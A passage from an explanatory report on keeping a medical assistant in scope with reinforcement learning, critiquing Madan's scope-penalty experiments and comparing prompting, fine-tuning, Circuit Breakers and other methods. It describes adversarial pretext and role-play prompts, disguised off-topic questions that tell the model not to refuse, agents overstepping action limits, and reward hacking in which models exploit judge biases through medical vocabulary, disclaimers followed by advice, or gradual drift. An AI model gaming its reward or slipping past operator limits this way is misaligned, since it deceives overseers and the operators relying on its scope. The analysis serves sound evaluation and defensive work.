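For developers who care most about helpfulness, Madan suggests an alternative, a checkpoint saved at step 1,000 of another run, which lost only 0.1 per cent by Claude's grading. That run's combined score rose from 0.765 at step 1,000 to 0.783 at step 3,000, but Madan ranks the earlier checkpoint as the best of all for helpfulness. So at least in this run, longer training raised the combined score without improving helpfulness, and probably reduced helpfulness somewhat.

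### Twenty-five prompts written to break the rules

Madan also wrote 25 prompts designed to get past the scope or safety rules. Six are direct requests for something out of scope, such as stock tips or marketing ideas for a clinic. Six more use a pretext, such as a story in which a doctor gives financial advice or a role-play in which the assistant becomes an investment adviser. Seven phrase the request in medical language. For example, one user says their crypto portfolio is having "a financial heart attack", and another wants a prescription for "sick" computer code. In the remaining six, a panicking user wants quick advice about an emergency, such as a toddler who isn't breathing or a double dose of painkillers.

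The untrained model broke the scope rule on 11 of the 25 prompts (44 per cent) and the trained model on 4 (16 per cent). Severe violations fell from 9 to 3. Neither model gave an answer that the check classed as a safety breach, so the test does not show which is safer. Answers below the helpfulness threshold fell from 8 to 7.

The emergency prompts are medical questions, so answers to them are unlikely to stray into finance or software. If none of the violations came from those prompts, violations on the other 19 fell from 11 to 4. The trained model therefore still drifted on about one in five of the prompts meant to draw it off topic, although most of these prompts are thinly disguised. A clinic receptionist would see through the crypto heart attack, for example.

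This test also used only 25 prompts, so four violations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 35 per cent. The direction of the change is credible, particularly because it matches the main test, but its size is uncertain.

Madan gives three pairs of answers from this test. In each, the untrained model starts to help with the computer, the code or the crypto portfolio, while the trained model declines in fewer than fifty words and refers the user to a suitable expert. These are real improvements for a clinic, but all three requests should be refused entirely, so they don't show whether the model can help with one part of a message and decline the other. The cough and phone plan example is better evidence of that, but it is only one example.

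### What did the penalty contribute?

Madan ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a system to find out what that component does. One trained the model on the judge's scores with the penalties disabled, and the other trained it on the penalties with the judge's scores disabled. Madan compared both resulting models with a fully trained model of middling quality, so that an unusually lucky run would not distort the comparison.

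| Reward used in training | Combined score (Claude) | Combined score (Gemini) | Scope score against full method (Claude) | Scope score against full method (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores and penalties | 0.783 | 0.860 | – | – |
| Judge's scores only | 0.771 | 0.855 | +0.4% | −1.6% |
| Penalties only | 0.737 | 0.783 | −10.8% | −17.1% |
| No training | 0.636 | 0.637 | – | – |

Removing the penalties hardly changed the scope score. Claude's grades were slightly higher without them and Gemini's were slightly lower. Removing the judge's scores but keeping the penalties lowered the scope score considerably.

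Madan nonetheless concludes that the rules are "essential for domain-specific adherence", and points to the sharp fall in the scope score when the model trained on penalties alone. But that run included the rules and lacked only the judge's scores, so the fall shows that the judge's scores matter. Showing that the rules are essential would require the scope score to fall when they are removed, and it did not. A few lines away in the same discussion, Madan concludes that the judge's scores taught the boundary better than the rules did, which the results do support. However, the paper's list of implications keeps the claim that the rules are essential, and the main results section likewise credits the large gain in scope to the policy engine.

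Training on penalties alone raised the model's combined score by about two thirds as much as the full method did, by either judge's grades. Madan does not give the middling model's scope score, but if it was close to the best model's, penalties alone raised the scope score from 0.56 to about 0.86 by Claude's grades and from 0.51 to about 0.75 by Gemini's. A developer who had only a penalty would therefore get a real improvement, but the ablation suggests that adding a penalty brings little or no further gain when a developer already rewards scope through a judge.

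Even that conclusion calls for caution. The full method's scope score was probably near its maximum, so a penalty could hardly raise it, and harder prompts or a less capable judge might change the result. The ablation also reports only averages. A penalty might make rare, flagrant violations rarer without moving the average much. Violation counts or results on the adversarial prompts would show this, but Madan does not report them for the reduced versions. The measure also favours training on the judge's scores, because that training rewarded nearly the same scope score that the test reports.

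It is also unclear whether the ablation removed every penalty. In the printed code, the scope score includes the penalty factor. If Madan switched off only the later steps, which scale the whole reward by that factor and subtract the severity penalty, the version without penalties still lost scope points under the same table. In that case the ablation would show that the extra penalties were redundant, but not whether the table was too.

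Judging by the training logs, the penalty may have been weaker than the formula implies, even in the full run. At the start of training, Madan reports averages of about 0.83 for safety, 0.52 for scope and 0.69 for helpfulness, and a combined reward of about 0.66, which matches the plain weighted sum of the three scores. If around a third of the answers had received −0.5 or −1 for violations, as the formula requires, the average reward should have been well under 0.4. The figures from the end of training also fit the plain sum. The logs may simply omit the penalties, which would be reasonable for a chart of progress, or the run may have applied them only through the scope score. The printed code doesn't settle the question because it leaves out the function that computes the combined reward.

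### Why a penalty alone gives so little guidance

Penalties alone did worst at scope, the one thing they were designed for. By the estimates above, scope accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of their shortfall in combined score. The likely reason is how group-relative training works.

Suppose the reward is −1 for a flagged answer and 0 for any other. In a group of six with one flagged answer, the average reward is −0.17, so the flagged answer has an advantage of −0.83 and the other five have +0.17 each. Those five may include a careful explanation of when a cough needs a doctor, a vague line about getting some rest, a refusal to answer any of the message, and a phone recommendation that the detector missed. Training reinforces the careful explanation no more than the others, because all five get the same reward.

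If no answer in a group of six is flagged, all six earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards, just as when every answer earns the same penalty. At the untrained model's violation rate of 34 per cent, about 8 per cent of groups would contain no flagged answer. At a rate of 4 per cent, about 78 per cent would. These figures assume that every prompt is equally likely to draw a violation. In practice violations cluster on certain prompts, so even more groups would have identical rewards. The model therefore learns quickly from a penalty while it breaks the rule often, and more slowly as it improves. The remaining violations are the hard ones, and the model rarely gets a training signal about them.

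A judge's score can guide training both before an answer counts as a violation and after violations have become rare. For example, an answer that is sound on the cough but ends with a remark about cheap tariffs may escape the flag and still get 0.8 for scope, while a cleaner answer gets 1.0. Adding the penalty to the score might change so little because the judge has usually marked down an out-of-scope answer already.

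Madan's version also has a smaller deduction for minor violations and, perhaps, the safety scheme's deductions for poor advice on seeking care. These add a few more levels of reward, but none of them separates a good in-scope answer from a mediocre one.

### How far to trust the numbers

The published results come from the best of 15 checkpoints, drawn from training runs with different random seeds. Madan apparently chose it by its combined score on the same 100 scenarios, as graded by Claude. Claude's grades weren't used as a reward in training, but the checkpoint that scores highest on a test tends to owe part of its lead to luck on that test. One of the example commands published with the code also passes the test scenarios to the training program as its evaluation set. That doesn't train the model on them, but it makes it easy to choose settings or checkpoints that happen to suit them.

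Selecting the best checkpoint seems to do little damage to the main result. The middling checkpoint scored 0.783, the best 0.795 and the untrained model 0.636, so the middling checkpoint has over 90 per cent of the gain. Selection matters more for the ablation. By Claude's grading, the full method and the version using only the judge's scores differ by 0.011, about as much as the full method's best and middling checkpoints. A difference that small could easily come from the random seed. The penalties-only version falls short by about four times as much, which is harder to dismiss.

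The paper is inconsistent about some details, though not in ways that would overturn the fall from 34 violations to 4. Besides the two sets of weights and the two descriptions of the detector, the experimental section gives the length of training as three passes through the data in one place and two in another, while the appendix lists three. The discussion gives the fall in violations as 89.7 per cent, but the results give about 88. Madan also reports a margin of error "across seeds" for the scores of a model trained from a single seed, so it isn't clear what the margin covers.

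The experiment's design limits what it can show. It tested only one small model, with a billion parameters. A model that size may learn cruder rules than a larger one would, or be worse at finding ways round a penalty, so the result could mislead in either direction. Each test prompt was a single message, whereas a real user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, insist, or lead up to the phone plan over several turns.

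No replication, published reply or revised version seems to have appeared since Madan released the paper in September 2025. Repeating the work should take few resources, because the code is public and, according to its instructions, needs a graphics card with only 8 gigabytes of memory. A replication would need the settings in the paper's appendix, because the defaults listed with the code have a learning rate about a third as high and a stronger pull towards the reference model.

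A replication would also need a better baseline. When a user called the untrained model "doc" and asked for help with some code, it replied that it was not a medical professional and asked which programming language the user was working in. That is sensible for a general assistant, but it suggests that the model had no effective instruction to act as a medical one. Madan does not compare the trained model with one clearly told at the start of each conversation to discuss only medicine. Such an instruction might have prevented some of the 30 violations that training removed.

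## How else are models taught to stay in scope, and how well do they do it?

The simplest alternative to a scope penalty is a written instruction to stay on the subject, a baseline that Madan's experiment lacked. How well it works depends mostly on the model. Given a detailed instruction, the best commercial models of 2025 refused nearly every off-topic question in a large test, while a model not much bigger than Madan's refused hardly any. For small models, the stronger alternative is training on examples of refusal, and its success depends heavily on which off-topic requests the examples include.

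### A written instruction and nothing else

Operators usually describe the scope in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such prompts. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a hotel-booking assistant. The prompts list what the assistant may and may not do, and include a standard refusal and a few sample replies.

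In each language tested, every assistant got 50 in-scope questions and 3,351 exam questions from fields such as astronomy and jurisprudence. Another model also rewrote each exam question to look like part of the assistant's job. A chemistry question for the bank helper might become a form to complete, with the possible answers listed as transaction codes. The table gives the results for English, in per cent.

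| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Open off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.3 (70 billion) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
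| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-3 (1.7 billion) | 81.6 | 18.5 | 1.0 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated are highly unsafe in this respect. That is fair for the models whose weights anyone can download, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly handled at least 94 per cent of each of the three kinds of question. Even so, a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will stay in scope, as Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an out-of-scope coding question by reworking the disguise further.

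The smallest model in the table accepted 82 per cent of in-scope questions and 81 per cent of open off-topic ones, so its refusals had almost nothing to do with the subject. An instruction alone would probably have done little to keep Madan's even smaller model in scope. This is only a guess, because exam questions are not much like a patient's questions about money.

The disguised questions test more than whether a model can recognise a subject. The instructions for disguising a question ask for a long role-play that tells the assistant not to refuse, for instance because a refusal would break a compliance audit. A model may refuse because this looks like manipulation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78 per cent of the disguised questions but 8 per cent of the open ones, which is hard to explain if it was judging the subject.

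A longer system prompt helps with open questions. Llama-3.3 refused 18 per cent of them with only the first paragraph of the prompt and 85 per cent with the first six, though the rate fell to 71 per cent with all eight. It refused at most 5 per cent of the disguised questions at any prompt length.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, either to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, or to restate the question in its shortest form before deciding whether to answer. The system-prompt reminder raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 per cent, and the model still accepted 98 per cent of in-scope questions. Restating the question worked slightly better for GPT-5, raising its refusals of disguised questions from 63 to 75 per cent.

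But with the reminder about the system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also accepted only 57 per cent of in-scope questions, down from 97 per cent, and Google's open model Gemma-3 accepted 37 per cent, down from 74 per cent. Both reminders make the model state "Yes" or "No" before it answers, so some of the gain may come simply from having to decide. A developer would need to test the reminders on each model, but that takes far less work than reinforcement learning.

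Most of these tests used single messages. In a follow-up, Llama-3.3 played a human-resources assistant and normally refused 99.6 per cent of openly off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused only 53 per cent of the openly off-topic ones that followed. Refusal rates for the other four models in the follow-up fell by between 0 and 29 percentage points.

Nobody seems to have rerun this test on the models of late 2026, but newer work covers related skills. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, with and without written limits on what they were allowed to do, and found that they kept to the limits in 34 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on the model. More capable models did not necessarily keep to the limits more often. However, these were limits on actions, and an agent under pressure to finish a task has a reason to overstep that a clinic's assistant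 does not have.

### Training on examples of refusal

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of training methods. They taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to perform certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to refuse everything else.

The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to answer accepted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. In preference training, the model was given both a real answer and the refusal for each request, and learned to favour the right one. This training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Another method trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal states to determine whether to let it answer.

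Circuit Breakers, a method developed to stop models from answering dangerous requests, changes those internal states directly. Training minimises

α × (distance between new and old states)² + β × max(0, cosine of the angle between new and old states)

where α and β are weights that change during training. The distance term applies to accepted requests and keeps their states where they were. The cosine term applies to refused requests and turns their states until they are at right angles to the originals, so the model can no longer produce its usual answer.

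The table shows two experiments with Mistral-7B. In one, the model had to accept six kinds of language task and learned to refuse mathematics and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In the other, it had to accept mathematics and program execution and learned to refuse the language tasks. The unseen requests included biology questions and general requests such as writing a recipe. The figures are the percentages of requests refused, so higher is better.

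| Method | Language model: kinds refused in training | Language model: unseen kinds | Mathematics model: kinds refused in training | Mathematics model: unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 70 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95 | 28 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 100 | 54 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 100 | 79 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 100 | 54 | 100 | 64 |
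| Probe | 100 | 91 | 100 | 93 |

Every trained method looks excellent when tested on the kinds of request it was trained to refuse. The fine-tuned language model refused only 28 per cent of off-topic requests of unseen kinds, fewer than the same model with only a system prompt. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than anything outside its tasks. A test that uses only familiar kinds of off-topic request would not detect this, and Madan's test probably has the same weakness.

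Fine-tuning scored 52 per cent on unseen requests when the training data covered six kinds of refusal, and 28 per cent when it covered two. The accepted tasks changed as well, and a recipe is further from mathematics than from story writing, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly by keeping the number of refused examples at 2,048 and spreading them over more kinds of task. Circuit Breakers did relatively well when there were few kinds, and fine-tuning became much stronger as the variety grew. The amount of data mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

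Yunis and colleagues advise starting with fine-tuning and a probe, and turning to Circuit Breakers only when varied examples are hard to get. Circuit Breakers were difficult to tune because small changes in the number of training steps caused large swings in performance. The refusals they produce are also useless as replies. When asked for a letter to a younger self, the model produced a string of "words" and "TV", which Yunis and colleagues counted as a rejection. A clinic would have to detect the gibberish and replace it with a polite message. Because the method acts on the request as a whole, it would probably also garble the cough advice in a message that mentions a phone plan, though none of the tasks mixed in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

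This comparison used a system prompt of only two sentences, so it understates how well prompting can work. Lei and colleagues' results with longer prompts suggest that a detailed prompt would have done better, at least on open requests.

Of these methods, preference training is the closest to a scope penalty, because both compare an answer with a refusal of the same request. It generalised better than fine-tuning in both experiments, by 26 percentage points each time. This is mildly encouraging for penalties, but each figure is an average over only two kinds of unseen request, and Yunis and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

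### Which examples to train on

The variety of the training data doesn't by itself explain when fine-tuning works. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples, half of them refusals, drawn from ten assistants. Both models then refused fewer openly off-topic questions. The refusal rate fell from 60 to 3 per cent for Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters and from 94 to 54 per cent for Gemma-3, although Gemma-3 improved on disguised questions.

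The most likely explanation is that Lei and colleagues were trying to teach something harder. In Yunis's experiments, the model learned one boundary and kept to it. Lei and colleagues wanted the model to read a boundary from any system prompt and apply it. A model may not learn to do that from ten example boundaries, however many questions go with each. Using a scope penalty to train a single medical assistant is closer to Yunis's task, but a company that wants one model to serve many operators has the harder task.

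Another approach is to train on examples near the boundary between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate on that topic from 9 to 85 per cent, but the model also began to refuse most of the harmless requests in a standard test. They then added pairs of similar requests, one to refuse and one to answer. On pairs held back from training, wrongful refusals fell from 33 to 4 per cent, while correct refusals fell only from 92 to 88 per cent.

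For the medical assistant, such a pair might be a request to compare phone plans and a question about whether late-night scrolling on a phone causes headaches. Both mention a phone, so the model can't use that word to tell which request is in scope and has to rely on something closer to the subject. A developer could also include the same pairs in the prompts for reinforcement learning, with or without a penalty.

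Models also need training examples of whole conversations, because users often drift off topic gradually. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) supplies synthetic conversations in which the user introduces a distractor, an off-topic turn that the assistant should steer away from. They cover fields such as banking, insurance and travel, with about 60 scenarios per field according to *EnSToM* (2025), which uses the same data. Models fine-tuned on these conversations did well against strong general models on a small set of distractors annotated by people. But *CantTalkAboutThis* acknowledges that synthetic distractors are less natural than human ones and easier to spot, so success on them may not carry over to real patients.

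When there are very few training examples, activation steering may work better than changing the model's weights. It adds a fixed direction to the model's internal states while it is answering, to make a chosen behaviour more likely. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compared steering with fine-tuning on 200 examples, using models that handle images as well as text. Steering did better in 41 of 48 settings, and prompting often produced almost no refusals. Lei and colleagues had more modest results with text. Steering their bank helper raised refusals of disguised questions from 24 to 45 per cent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3, and from 0 to 6 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

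### Rewarding a refusal when the evidence is missing

Reinforcement learning has been studied more on a related kind of boundary. In retrieval-based question answering, software fetches documents and the model should answer only from them. If they don't contain the answer, the model should decline, even if the question is on the right subject. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that even leading models struggle to judge when to decline if the retrieved material is flawed.

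Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to do this. They prepared each question with the right documents, with irrelevant ones mixed in, and with only irrelevant ones. In the last case the correct response was the code "NO-RES". The model gained points for a correct response and lost the same number for a wrong one, with the stakes rising from 3 to 7 points during training. It also received scores for general quality and format, and a relevance reward:

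relevance reward = relevance of the model's reasoning − relevance of the best single document

A ranking model scores how relevant the trained model's reasoning and each document are to the question. The reward is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every individual document, which encourages the trained model to combine evidence from several.

| Training | Correctly declines without evidence | Correct answers with evidence | Correct answers with irrelevant documents added |
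|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% | 40% |
| All rewards except relevance | 95% | 49% | 44% |
| All rewards | 90% | 54% | 54% |

Most of the model's improvement at declining came without the relevance reward. That reward improved the answers and reduced wrongful refusals, though these stayed well above the untrained model's level. So an exact check taught the model when to decline and a learned score helped keep it useful, whereas in Madan's experiment the learned score taught the boundary.

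The difference probably comes from how the software determined the right answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke removed the evidence themselves, so they could label a question unanswerable without using a detector. Nobody can label a phone-plan tip out of scope that way once the model has written it in its own words. Their check also deducted points for declining an answerable question, which a scope penalty does not do.

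Constructed labels can also cover less obvious cases. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, had a language model list the claims in a news article, hide some and guess what was missing. They discarded guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions that sound relevant but have no answer in the text. People checked a sample of 216 questions, including ordinary answerable ones, and found that the automatic labels were right 95 per cent of the time. A developer could build near misses for a medical boundary in a similar way, though people would have to decide where the boundary lies.

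### Penalties in assistants that companies have deployed

Companies also use reinforcement learning to keep customer-service assistants within their rules. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such assistant at ByteDance. A judge model scores each answer against weighted criteria written for that conversation, and one criterion deducts two points for answering an out-of-scope question directly. Later in training, a rule-based check also looks for prohibited terms.

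This is close to a scope penalty in a product with real users, but its effect is unclear because Gao and colleagues didn't remove the check for prohibited terms separately or measure scope on its own. Removing all the weighted criteria lowered the score for following service policy only from 4.19 to 4.10 out of 5. In live tests, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved was 18 to 29 per cent higher with the full system than with the existing assistant.

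Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, ran a more informative experiment at the company T-Tech. Their assistant answers questions about referral programmes, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The basic reward measured whether the assistant's facts had support in its documents and records, and whether it covered the verified facts in a human operator's reply. They then multiplied the reward by

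0.4 + 0.6 × g

where g is a judge's score for compliance with the assistant's rules, such as not telling invited customers what bonus the inviter receives. Even an answer with g at zero keeps 40 per cent of its reward, so this penalty is much milder than Madan's.

Adding the penalty cut the share of written answers flagged for unsupported facts or broken rules from 26.7 to 17.2 per cent. The share of conversations in which the assistant gave a written answer rose from 70 to 80 per cent, so the improvement did not come from answering less often. The test favours the penalty because both counted broken rules, but the gain is large and the comparison changed only one component.

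Later, with an improved basic reward, they replaced the general compliance score with ten specific checks based on errors that professional assessors had found, and added a penalty for missing what the customer wanted. The share of answers flagged fell again, from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent, and the share that addressed the customer's need rose by 10 percentage points. Because several things changed at once, these gains can't be credited to the specific checks alone.

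Stoianov and colleagues also compared prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same 500 conversations. The untrained model had 68.6 per cent of its answers flagged with its original prompt and 58.6 per cent with an automatically improved one. Fine-tuning on filtered examples from GPT-5.5 reduced the rate to 13.6 per cent, and the final version of reinforcement learning reduced it to 8.6. In live use, human assessors found critical errors in 3.1 per cent of reviewed conversations with the fine-tuned model and 0.9 per cent with the final reinforcement-learning model. These live results are valuable because they don't depend on a judge model, but they cover accuracy and service rules, and an assistant can be accurate and follow those rules while discussing the wrong subject.

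Other organisations keep a model in scope without changing its weights. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) describes a system at UNICC, a United Nations computing centre, that has to answer in-scope questions from retrieved evidence and refuse the rest. The system relies on retrieval and separate refusal classifiers, much like the run-time filters described earlier.

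### Penalty, data or judgement?

Madan's penalty added almost nothing, while Stoianov's penalty reduced flagged answers by a third. The two results are consistent if a penalty helps only when it adds information missing from the rest of the reward. Madan's judge already scored scope, whereas Stoianov's basic reward covered only facts, so it did not discourage accurate statements that broke a rule. On this reading, most of the benefit comes from the judgement of what is out of scope, which a developer could give the model as a score, a penalty or a set of labelled examples.

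Training data limits what any of these methods can achieve. A penalty can't teach a model to avoid discussing phone plans if no training prompt leads it to discuss them, unless the lesson carries over from other subjects. Yunis and colleagues found that with fine-tuning it often doesn't carry over, even when the model almost always refuses the subjects it was trained to refuse. Preference training and Circuit Breakers did better with the same data, so the method matters too.

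No published study seems to have compared a system prompt, fine-tuning, preference training, Circuit Breakers and a scope penalty on one test. Stoianov and colleagues come closest, but their test doesn't measure subject boundaries. The existing scores can't be compared directly, because a disguised exam question, a request for a recipe and a patient's question about money differ too much in difficulty. A fair comparison would give every trained method the same prompts and definition of scope, and include subjects missing from training and messages that mix subjects, like the one about the cough and the phone plan. It should also include a large model with a careful system prompt, since for many operators that is the realistic alternative to training a small one.

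## How can an answer pass the penalty and still be out of scope?

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to decide which answers count as out of scope, and a written rule will misclassify some answers. If the developer uses a penalty, training then reinforces the out-of-scope answers that the rule fails to catch. A reviewer can find many of these mistakes by reading the rule before training starts.

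The table lists six faults, each with an example of an answer that could pass the penalty. No published study seems to have reported any of these faults in a model trained with a scope penalty, so "observed" means that researchers saw a close equivalent under another kind of reward. "Inferred" means only that the fault follows from how the reward works.

| Fault in the rule | Answer that could pass | Status |
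|---|---|---|
| The rule table omits a combination | Asked about savings, the assistant says money worries raise blood pressure and recommends an index fund | Inferred from published code |
| The check responds to vocabulary | "To cure an unhealthy phone bill, take one SIM-only plan a month" | Equivalent observed |
| A disclaimer counts as a refusal | "I can't advise on phone plans, but 10 gigabytes is plenty for most people" | Equivalent observed |
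| A class covers too much | Asked about a rejected insurance claim, the assistant drafts a legal complaint | Inferred |
| The check sees one answer at a time | Over four replies, advice on sleep turns into advice on a phone contract | Inferred |
| The rule covers subjects but not roles | "That rash is eczema" | Inferred |

### A missing pair and a generous default

Madan's check sets the penalty according to the class of the question and the class of the answer. There are four classes, from S0 (core medicine) to S3 (clearly outside medicine), so there are 16 possible pairs. The published function immediately passes every S0 answer, and every S1 answer (on matters integral to care, such as health insurance) unless the question is S0. It looks up the other nine pairs in a table, which has entries for only eight of them.

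The missing pair is an S3 question, which has nothing to do with medicine, and an S2 answer, which is loosely connected to healthcare. When the code finds no entry for a pair, it returns a default of 1.0, which means no penalty. An S2 answer therefore keeps 30 per cent of its reward if the question was core medicine, but all of it if the question was S3.

Suppose a user asks how to invest some savings. Plain investment advice is classed as S3 and keeps none of its reward. If the model adds a sentence about money worries and blood pressure, and the judge therefore classes the answer as S2, the same advice keeps its full weighted score of, say, 0.7. An S2 answer to a core medical question would drop from 0.7 to 0.21.

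The omission might be deliberate, since an answer closer to healthcare than the question is arguably an improvement, but the code has no comment about it. The judge's separate yes-or-no verdict on out-of-domain advice is also a safeguard, because a yes still counts as a violation.

The model doesn't seem to have exploited the gap. Madan reports that 96 of the trained model's 100 test answers were S0, so at most four could have passed this way. Exploiting the gap would have raised its score little, because polite refusals also scored well, between 0.84 and 0.95 in the three published examples. The gap would matter more if the judge marked refusals down as unhelpful.

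The fix is to add the missing pair and change the default to zero. Only class labels that the code doesn't recognise should then reach the default, and those need the stricter default too. For example, if the judge returned "S2/S3" instead of a single class, the printed code would find no match and apply no penalty. There are only 16 pairs, so a reviewer can write them all out and check each one.

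### The crashing PC

Passing every S0 answer, whatever the user asked, is mostly sensible. If someone asks about a phone plan and the assistant offers help with their cough instead, it has stayed in scope. But the scheme has no class for refusals, so a refusal with no medical content can also be classed as S0.

In one of Madan's adversarial prompts, a user called the assistant "doc" and asked what diagnostic to run on a crashing PC. The trained model replied that it "can't recommend diagnostic tests or procedures" and suggested an IT professional or the manufacturer's support team. The check put this reply in S0, and the reply scored 0.95 overall.

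The outcome is right, since the user gets no computer advice and learns where to find some. But the assistant should decline because the question is about a computer, and it objects to diagnostic tests instead. The reply sounds like a refusal memorised from medical questions, perhaps triggered by the word "diagnostic". If so, the model might well help a user who asked how to stop a PC from crashing.

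There is some evidence against this reading. The reply later mentions the PC and recommends the right kind of expert, and in the other two published examples the model names the right subject when it declines (investment advice and technical support). One odd sentence isn't enough to show whether this reading is right, and the scope class doesn't help, because a refusal gets S0 whether its reason is right or wrong.

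### Medical words

An out-of-scope answer could pass a keyword-list detector by using the right vocabulary. A judge model can have a similar weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known weaknesses to see whether a model would find them. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on health questions and on general instructions. In each run, they added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had one chosen feature: specific words, a set format, a blessing or praise for itself.

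The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Typically, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On general instructions, the model began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 but took until about step 478 to exploit self-praise. Wang and colleagues link this delay to how often each feature already appeared in good answers, which they measure early in training with an odds ratio:

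OR = (odds that a good answer has the feature) / (odds that a poor answer has it)

The ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words and 0.53 for self-praise. Six runs are too few to be sure why, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever good answers have in common, so a feature that often appears in them spreads before the bonus has much effect.

A medical assistant's in-scope answers will almost always contain medical words. If 90 per cent of in-scope answers mention a symptom or a treatment, and 30 per cent of drifting answers do, the odds ratio is 9 divided by 0.43, or about 21. So if the judge scores answers with such words even slightly higher, the model will probably learn to use them early in training.

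In Madan's adversarial prompts, the user supplied the medical language, as in the crypto portfolio with a heart attack, and the trained model usually recognized that the request was off-topic. The prompts don't test whether the model would itself use medical language to make off-topic advice look acceptable, which remains an open question.

Wang and colleagues suspect that two of the runs showed no hacking because the rewarded features, blessings in one and a set format in the other, were so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much longer to find them. Medical vocabulary is common in a medical assistant's answers, so rarity is unlikely to prevent hacking there.

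### A disclaimer followed by the advice

The model already used disclaimers before any scope training. In all three of Madan's published comparisons, the untrained model opens with one, such as "I'm not a doctor", before it starts to help. The check classed all three answers as S3, so a disclaimer alone wasn't enough to pass. But an answer with a longer refusal and a shorter tip at the end would be harder to catch, and training could produce one just by changing the proportions.

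Judges make this kind of mistake during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. Three stronger models from different companies then marked the same answers. In 53,447 cases, the training judge had credited a criterion that all three rejected.

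In 33 per cent of these cases, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. A scope rule can have this form, for example "declines the off-topic request and gives no advice on it". A disclaimer meets the first part, and a careless judge may not check the second. In another 21 per cent, the judge had checked only that the answer was on the right broad topic, which is the error an out-of-scope answer would exploit by using medical vocabulary.

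The rule writer can reduce the risk by having the judge decide separately whether the answer declines and whether it contains any off-topic advice. The penalty should depend only on the second verdict. Otherwise, a model can earn credit by adding a standard disclaimer, a problem Mahmoud and colleagues warn about for safety criteria in general.

### Neighbouring subjects

An answer keeps its full reward if it is classed as S1, which includes health insurance. A developer might reasonably want the assistant to explain what an insurance excess is, but the same class could also include advice on which policy to buy or how to fight a rejected claim.

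In one of Madan's own prompts, a user asks how to legally force an insurer to pay for treatment. Madan lists this as out of scope, yet an answer about an insurance claim fits the description of S1. The answer keeps its full reward if the judge treats it as insurance and loses all of it if the judge treats it as law. The reward therefore favours legal advice that reads like a guide to insurance paperwork.

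Of the 100 test answers, 96 were in S0, so the trained model evidently made little use of S1 either. But this count can't reveal out-of-scope answers that the judge accepted because they were disguised as core medicine.

A list of permitted tasks would help more than adding classes. The judge could use a rule such as "May explain what a policy covers, but may not compare policies or advise on a dispute" to check which task an answer performs, not just whether it is about insurance. The list would also protect users, because if the developer banned insurance altogether, the assistant would refuse questions that it should answer.

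### Drift over several turns

Madan's published code gives the judge one question and one answer, with no earlier conversation. That suits single messages, but if a developer applied the same check to each reply in a longer conversation, the model could gradually drift out of scope without being penalized.

Suppose a user says that worrying about bills keeps them awake. The assistant gives advice on sleep, which is core medicine, and suggests dealing with the largest bill first. The user says the largest bill is for their phone and asks how to make it less stressful. That question is loosely connected to health, so it is S2, and an S2 answer to an S2 question incurs no penalty. Two replies later the assistant is recommending a phone contract. Every reply was close to the question before it, so each one probably scored well for helpfulness.

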